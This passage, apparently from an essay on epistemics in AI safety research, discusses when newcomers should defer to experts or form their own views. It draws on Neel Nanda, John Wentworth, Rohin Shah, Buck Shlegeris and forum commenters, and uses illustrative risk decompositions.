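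Wentworth's example of someone who is not acting is Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning. When a network learns from long sequences, the signal that trains it tends to grow too large or shrink towards zero. Wentworth says a person thinking about this problem would naturally arrive at the design in a paper by Bengio and colleagues, but would be unlikely to find it by trying random designs. He says the median person in machine learning installs some libraries, adjusts a few things and sees what works.

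Bengio's models need not all be true to be useful. Wentworth compares a person without a model to someone in a dark room who keeps walking into the same wall in different places without realising it is a wall. Someone who guesses there is a wall can test the guess and plan around the wall, even if they are sometimes wrong about where it runs. This supports Shah's claim that inside views can help research whether or not they are more accurate than the experts'.

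Wentworth allows that people can succeed without models. His grandfather did well as an estate agent for most of his life without ever asking why clients came to him. They came because he met people through local events and politics, and when he withdrew from these in old age, he did not understand why business was slow. Wentworth says this sort of success depends on good feedback and plenty of easy discoveries.

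In AI safety, an experimenter soon learns whether a method changes a network's behaviour, but nobody can yet check whether a research agenda will prevent a catastrophe. By Wentworth's reasoning, people without models may stumble on useful techniques, but they are much less likely to stumble on the right agenda.

Wentworth and Nanda agree on more than their tone suggests. Wentworth also thinks that most other people lack models, so a newcomer who feels like an impostor may be no worse than average. His remedy is to admit to being at an early stage and treat learning as the main job, which means doing the everyday work, finding out exactly why an experiment failed, planning backwards from big goals, and expecting to need a few years. Nanda likewise expects views to grow out of work over years. But Nanda tells people who find forming views too stressful that they may stop, while Wentworth thinks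 the line "nobody knows what they're doing" is meant to comfort people rather than to be true. Nanda's guess about how many people find the process unhealthy doesn't show which of them is right, because a person can be miserable about lacking a model and still be correct that they lack one.

The replies to Wentworth mostly concerned his picture of machine learning. TurnTrout, a LessWrong user, asked what observations the claim about the median person was based on. Wentworth answered that it was mainly an overall impression from courses, papers, CVs and conversations, and explained what he was looking for with the example of training that has stalled. Someone who thinks the network is stuck in a bad spot can do little except start again from somewhere else, but someone who thinks it is moving slowly along the floor of a long, narrow valley can measure the valley's shape, look for updates that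 bounce from side to side, or switch to a training method suited to valleys, and should expect the results to agree. The second person has a gears-level model, even if the model is wrong.

The best objection came from Thomas Kwa, who had seen many papers with deep models behind them at ICML, a large machine learning conference, probably well over 5% of the total. He suspected that researchers do have models but rationally trust experiments more. His example was PPO and TRPO, two methods for limiting how much an AI system's behaviour changes in one training step. PPO works better, even though its mathematical justification is weaker. Wentworth replied that he would have guessed 10–20% of papers, and that inventing either method required someone to realise that oversized steps were causing the trouble. This is a good answer about invention, but it leaves open Kwa's other suggestion, that a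 researcher trying to make AI more capable might gain more from running experiments faster than from understanding more.

Nathaniel Monson described an experience that supports both sides. He had spent about six months attending the group meetings of a leading machine learning professor, whose questions were almost all about whether a model could be made to do something. The professor had considered why networks are good at what they do, and thought the question too hard. Monson was struck by this lack of interest in explanation, but he also considered the professor an exceptionally good researcher. Very good work in machine learning evidently does not always require the kind of model Wentworth wants.

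Two other readers explained why people might continue to work without models. One, dr_s, pointed out that institutions judge researchers by metrics and on a schedule, which makes small, repeatable results a safer goal than spending years trying to understand something. The other, Louis Jaburi, thought that impostor syndrome is less about ignorance than about knowing less than other people. If so, Wentworth's remedy may not cure the feeling, since a newcomer who builds good models will probably end up working with people whose models are better.

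### Motivation

Nanda puts motivation above research quality in his own case, because he overthinks things. He calls this "much more a fact about personal psychology" than a general statement about how to have an impact. Other people choose a research direction because it suits them or they find it fun, and may not need to be convinced it is the best one.

Nanda thinks the main drawback for assistants, engineers and operations staff of doing what a trusted person recommends is that it may reduce their motivation. How much this matters is up to them. In August he added that people who find forming an inside view really hard and unmotivating should take this as a sign that their comparative advantage lies elsewhere.

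A view can motivate someone without being accurate. Trammell made a similar point about company founders, who may benefit from overconfidence. But the conviction that gets a researcher through a hard year may also keep them on an agenda they should have left. Nanda avoids this by drawing his motivation from the effort to think for himself. As long as he has tried hard to do that, he feels all right about the work, even when he knows his own view may not be very accurate and defers heavily to others on big decisions.

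## Nanda's advice on deferring and on building a view

Forming a view takes years, and newcomers have to choose jobs long before then. Nanda advises them to make the best choice they can with what they know now, allowing for what they might learn along the way, and to change course later if needed. He thinks the question of whether AI is an existential risk is much harder than most thesis topics, and after more than a year of full-time safety research he was still "very confused". Gathering information also takes time, and past some point a person who keeps thinking is just putting off the decision.

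This works best for reversible decisions. When Nanda joined Anthropic, he expected that he could leave within a few months without hard feelings if the work wasn't useful or didn't suit him. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours more generally that people should say yes to opportunities, even scary ones, if the downside is fairly low. This advice is less useful to someone considering dropping out of medical school or founding an organisation that other people will depend on, who has more reason to think first.

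Nanda suggests spending 10% of working time on big questions, which is about half a day a week, or a little under 200 hours a year. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had each spent at least hundreds of hours on AI timelines alone, so someone who follows the rule will still be deferring on most questions after several years, which Nanda accepts. The figure is a rule of thumb, and he gives no argument for 10% over 5% or 20%.

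Nanda bases big decisions on his all-things-considered view rather than his own impression, and that view takes into account other people's opinions, including those of outsiders. In 2022 he wrote that the vast majority of the world thought AI safety was nonsense, and that nobody should throw their life away on a controversial idea without taking this seriously. Considering only the views of five respected alignment researchers would leave this evidence out, since people who thought the field was nonsense mostly didn't join it.

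Richard Ngo raised a similar problem in reply to Buck Shlegeris, who had written that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved. Ngo made an exception for any question on which the whole movement is wrong. He said that the longest-standing members will tend to have the worst opinions on such a question, and that nobody in the movement will notice.

### Choosing whom to trust

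Nanda warns against deferring to people because they are charismatic, high-status or well-credentialed. He would ask how hard they have thought about the question and whether they would know if they were wrong. Mathematicians find out whether their proofs work, so he would hesitate to disagree with most algebraic geometers. As far as he can tell, moral philosophers get no such feedback, so he is more comfortable disagreeing with many of them by being a committed consequentialist (someone who judges actions by their results).

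Someone can pass this test on one subject and fail it on a related one. Nanda would defer to a Cambridge mathematics professor about mathematical facts, but not about how best to teach mathematics to undergraduates, because the professor has not tried enough teaching methods to know whether a much better one exists.

Weak feedback reduces an expert's advantage over a newcomer, but it doesn't give the newcomer an advantage. Nanda gets no feedback when he is wrong about consequentialism either. If the experts on a question get only weak feedback, everyone, including newcomers, should be less confident about it.

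AI strategy is a question of this kind. Nanda applied the test to researchers like himself in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* (2025). After his talks on interpretability, people ask him whether the work will really help with alignment, or whether any of it matters if some AI companies don't take alignment seriously. He thinks they give his answers far too much weight because they assume a good researcher must also be a good strategist. He calls a research record "weak evidence" of strategic judgement in the post's summary and "moderate evidence" in its main text, but he considers it far from sufficient.

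His main reason is that strategy work provides less feedback than experimental research. An interpretability researcher runs experiments and finds out fairly soon whether an idea was wrong, while a strategist extrapolates from past trends, reasons by analogy, and may never learn whether the result was nonsense. Some researchers who do very well with frequent feedback do badly without it. They form bad opinions about strategy and keep them because they never get evidence strong enough to change their minds.

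Nanda thinks ground-breaking research, such as Olah's early work, is better evidence than ordinary research, especially if someone has done it more than once. He feels that many of his own projects tackled the easier problems available. But even ground-breaking research shows an ability to pursue ambitious goals, which is different from knowing which goals will matter when artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work) arrives.

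A strategist needs enough technical knowledge to notice when they are saying something deeply confused and to judge what a technique may eventually be able to do, but they don't need to have read every recent paper or to write efficient code. They need to know about many things that research never tests, such as how future AI systems will behave, whether governments will start a Manhattan Project for AGI, how much companies will pay for safety, which company is likely to reach AGI first, and whether being first will mean much if several companies get there in stages. They also have to compare the risk of losing control of AI with the risks of misuse and accidents. Nanda says that most researchers, himself included, did not reach their positions by being good at strategy.

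Time spent thinking about strategy helps, and researchers often have more of it. But Nanda warns that people's opinions often largely reflect whom they talk to most. He advises learning many people's views well enough to argue for them coherently, then combining them into an overall picture. He thinks forming one's own views can be valuable too, but is "also somewhat overrated". He holds research leaders to a higher standard and says they should spend a fair amount of time on strategy.

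### How to recognise a good strategist

Poor feedback makes good strategists hard to identify as well as hard to train. One commenter, who works on strategy in AI policy, suggested looking for people who had influenced governments or had spotted something important years before others did. Someone replied that many influential politicians have been incompetent in other ways, and that spotting things early is just a special case of a good forecasting record. The first commenter had already conceded that forecasting records are little help in judging how well someone predicts the distant future, which many strategic questions concern.

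Another reader asked how to evaluate strategic opinions, since the people who have shown strategic skill often have an agenda. Nanda admitted, "I don't have a great answer to this one." He looks for a record of non-trivial predictions, and for coherent models of the world that seem to predict correctly, though he thinks the second produces more false positives. On subjects he knows well, he gives particular credit to people whose positions he once thought wrong or ridiculous and later accepted, and he named Shlegeris and Olah as examples. This test is useful because it doesn't reward people for agreeing with him at the outset. But newcomers can't use it yet, because they have no subject they know well and few past opinions to revise.

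A third commenter thought the post changed little for most people. If even researchers can't reliably tell who is good at strategy, a layperson has no realistic alternative to taking researchers seriously. Learning that every adviser is less reliable than you thought doesn't change whom you listen to, but it should make you much less certain. This seems right, and Nanda replied similarly that everyone is quite confused and that the people who seem competent disagree too much to be very accurate.

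Two others doubted that better advice would change how people behave. One argued that audiences ask Nanda about the future because he is prominent and might have inside information, just as people ask film stars about geopolitics, and not because they mistake research skill for strategic skill. The other predicted that some junior researchers would take his modesty as one more reason to trust him. Nanda agreed, and found this annoying. He said he had used himself as the example partly to avoid criticising anyone else, and that his real aim was to get people to defer more intelligently.

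### What this does to the five researchers

In 2022, Nanda proposed two baselines for deferring, which were to take the majority view of five "smart & high-status" researchers or to copy one of them at random. Both look worse after his 2025 post, which explains why even a deserved reputation for research is a poor guide to strategy. He had also warned against choosing people for their status six months before he proposed the baselines. If the lack of feedback lowers each researcher's chance of being right on a yes-or-no question from 60% to 55%, a majority of five is right 59% of the time instead of 68%. These figures assume that the researchers' errors are independent, so a majority of researchers who mostly talk to one another will do worse.

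But the 2022 prediction was only that the baselines would beat most inside views, and a newcomer forms a view of AI strategy with the same lack of feedback and less knowledge. The prediction can therefore hold even though the five deserve less trust. The 2025 post hardly affects the prediction on technical questions within their own field, where experiments correct them. The later advice also improves on the vote, because a person who has learned why the five disagree can respond to new evidence.

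Nanda extended this argument in a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that people in AI safety tend to be overconfident about the future, and that he refuses to state in public when he expects AGI or how likely he thinks a catastrophe is. People anchor on what a prominent researcher says without asking whether being good at interpretability makes that researcher a good forecaster. His refusal prevents some careless copying, but it also removes an estimate that others could have averaged with their own. Lewis's advice to publish one's independent judgement and label it as such would avoid more of that loss.

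Nanda's other reason was that the exact numbers rarely change what the field should do. He finds it plausible enough to plan for that AGI comes very soon, in 10 to 20 years, or much later. He would put a lot of effort into the case where it comes soon, some into work that takes at least six months to produce results, and some into work that takes five years or more. If he is right, newcomers don't need to settle much of what they thought they had to. They still have to choose which of these to work on, but they can base much of that choice on personal fit.

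Nanda also changed his mind about interpretability, his own specialism. He told 80,000 Hours that he had once hoped researchers might fully understand neural networks, but that this ambition "just hasn't worked out very well", although he still expects the field to be useful. A newcomer who deferred to him in 2022 would have adopted that hope. In a December talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he described how his team had moved to work it can check on today's models, using measurable tasks as stand-ins for later safety goals. This gives the team much more feedback on whether a method works, but whether the tasks are good stand-ins is still a strategic judgement.

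### Paraphrasing, and understanding before evaluating

Nanda also builds his own views by learning other people's. He asks researchers why, concretely, their work reduces existential risk, where they most disagree with others, and why they aren't working on something else. Then he repeats their answers in his own words and asks what he has got wrong. People find it easier to correct a summary than to explain something from scratch, and listeners who try to summarise soon notice what they haven't understood. If this isn't possible during the conversation, he recommends writing a summary afterwards and sending it to the researcher for comments.

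Nanda pays most attention to cruxes, the claims that would lead researchers to work on something else if they changed their minds. He also tries to find out whether researchers chose a direction because it seemed most important or because they enjoy it, since only the first reason is an argument for the direction. And he asks questions that may sound stupid. He roughly estimates that 90% of the time the expert is right and he learns something, and the other 10% of the time the expert has missed something.

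In August, Nanda advised people to separate understanding a view from evaluating it. The reader first accepts the assumptions, makes the argument as strong as possible and marks any dubious step as an extra assumption, and only then evaluates it. One exercise is to set a timer for five minutes, list as many objections as possible and discard the bad ones only afterwards. Another is to find at least one point of agreement before objecting. He thinks people otherwise tend to accept ideas that feel obvious without examining them and to dismiss strange ones too quickly.

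Shlegeris says people can learn a speaker's whole position or "scrap them for parts", judging each piece on its merits and keeping the good ones. He thinks people should do some of both, because learning a whole position takes time.

### Zooming in

To turn all this into a view of one's own, Nanda recommends "zooming in": starting with a large claim, splitting it into smaller ones, and then splitting those. He divides the claim that it is valuable to work on reducing existential risk from AGI into four:

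1. AGI will probably arrive within 50 years.
2. By default, it will probably want to do something catastrophic.
3. If it wants to, it will probably succeed.
4. People can do something today to make this less likely.

A newcomer may still have to defer on each of these claims, but each is a smaller black box than the one they started with. The slides in *Forming Inside Views on AI Safety* support the first claim by arguing that a good enough language model would be as intelligent as a human, that current techniques will keep improving with more data and computing power, and that there will be enough computing power by 2070. They also list objections to the second claim, including that nobody has an economic reason to build a dangerous system, that alignment will turn out to be easy, and that AGI may not want anything.

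Shlegeris had proposed something very similar two years earlier, borrowing an idea from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A mathematician using Lean can write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved, and Lean will accept the step and check the rest. They can start with one "sorry" for the whole theorem, replace it with three smaller ones, and continue until none are left. Shlegeris wants people to know where the "sorrys" are in their beliefs. Someone who writes "I believe this because Nick Bostrom says so" can go on believing it, but now knows what kind of news should change their mind.

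Nanda learned this from his own experience. The argument that first convinced him was roughly that superintelligence would be a big deal and nobody knew what goal to give it. He later saw that the argument assumed AI would not become powerful gradually, that no other drastic technology would come first, and that useful research was possible before anyone knew how AGI would work. He had mistaken a sketch of a proof for a complete one, though he thinks there are good answers on all three points and that believing the argument did him no harm.

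A mathematician can eventually remove every "sorry", but claims about AI remain uncertain, so it helps to attach probabilities to them. Suppose a newcomer gives the first claim 0.7, the second 0.4 if the first is true, and the third 0.5 if both are. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The chance of a catastrophe by this route is then

0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14.

The fourth claim determines how much of this risk anyone could remove, but doesn't affect the risk itself. If the newcomer took the 0.4 from one researcher and then finds an equally credible one who says 0.1, using the second number lowers the answer to 0.035, a quarter of what it was.

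Cutting any of the three numbers to a quarter would have the same effect, so the multiplication alone can't show which borrowed belief matters most. That depends on how widely trustworthy people disagree about each one. With some invented ranges, changing one number at a time gives:

| Claim | First number | Range among people one trusts | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI within 50 years | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
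| It would tend to cause catastrophe | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.035 to 0.28 |
| It would succeed | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.08 to 0.22 |

Here the second claim deserves the newcomer's time, and the real disagreement about it is also wide. Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that he considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, so a newcomer who trusts Shah will enter a lower estimate than one who trusts a more pessimistic researcher. Even then, investigating the claim is worthwhile only if the result could change a decision. Someone who would work on AI safety as readily at 3.5% as at 14% doesn't need to refine the estimate.

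Zooming in can also mislead. If the newcomer gives each of the slides' three sub-claims about AGI a probability of 0.8, their product is 0.51, well below the original 0.7. The original estimate may have been too high, or the sub-claims may describe only one route to AGI, through language models. Every extra step lowers the product, so a person who keeps splitting a claim without looking for other routes can end up doubting almost anything. Outside mathematics, Shlegeris prefers weighing many separate arguments to relying on one complete calculation.

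### Shah's doubts about the method

Shah strongly recommended the exercises but had doubts about zooming in. He agreed that the tree of sub-claims is a decent measure of how detailed someone's view is, since it shows how far they can go before they have to defer. He was less sure that it is a good way to build a view, because the hard part is finding the right sub-claims. A beginner's first and second levels will be bad and will change over time, and even he and Shlegeris divide the case for AI safety differently. Shah thought the method was more useful for someone who already has a fairly full view and expects the top of their tree to stay the same for a few years.

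The slides show how easily this goes wrong. One objection they list to the second claim is that the world will get warning shots, smaller incidents that reveal the danger in time. Warning shots would make an AI system less likely to succeed in doing harm, or give people more chance to act, but they wouldn't stop it from wanting to, so they belong under the third or fourth claim. A newcomer who lowered both the 0.4 and the 0.5 because of them would be counting them twice. Nanda broadly agreed with most of Shah's comments and didn't defend zooming in against this one. The method probably works better if a newcomer borrows the first tree from an experienced researcher and expects to redraw it.

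Shah also had trouble picturing someone who understands a view well enough to predict what its holder would say about new evidence, but can't evaluate the view. Nanda conceded that this would be surprising. He had in mind a person who sees that short timelines follow if AI keeps improving with scale, but doesn't know why people expect that to continue and is content to defer on it. Shah replied that the part of the view this person can't evaluate is exactly the part they don't understand. He added that this was mostly a disagreement about wording. Either way, the person has found a "sorry", and their uncertainty about that step carries over into any decision they have to make.

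Nanda and Shah differed more on how views form. Nanda had written that nobody gets an inside view by locking themselves in a room for months and meditating on safety. Shah answered that this was more or less how he had formed his. He had read what others wrote and talked to other junior graduate students who were trying to orient themselves, and the safety work he did at the time was mostly irrelevant to that view. He argued that research on a topic gives a person a view of that topic, but a view of the whole problem has to come from thinking, because nobody can run experiments on AGI. Nanda accepted that his advice may not generalise, since he finds long solitary study hard and exhausting and had learned more from meeting people in the field with different perspectives.

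The same difference affects how broad a view should be. Shah agreed with Nanda that people who have already chosen a specialism should concentrate on it, but pointed out that choosing one is an important decision and that a broader view helps with it. He still thought it reasonable to choose by deferring and build a view afterwards. Even his own broad view relies partly on other people's conclusions. He considers himself to have an inside view on forecasting AGI by comparing computers with the human brain, but he has never checked the data on how fast computer chips improve.
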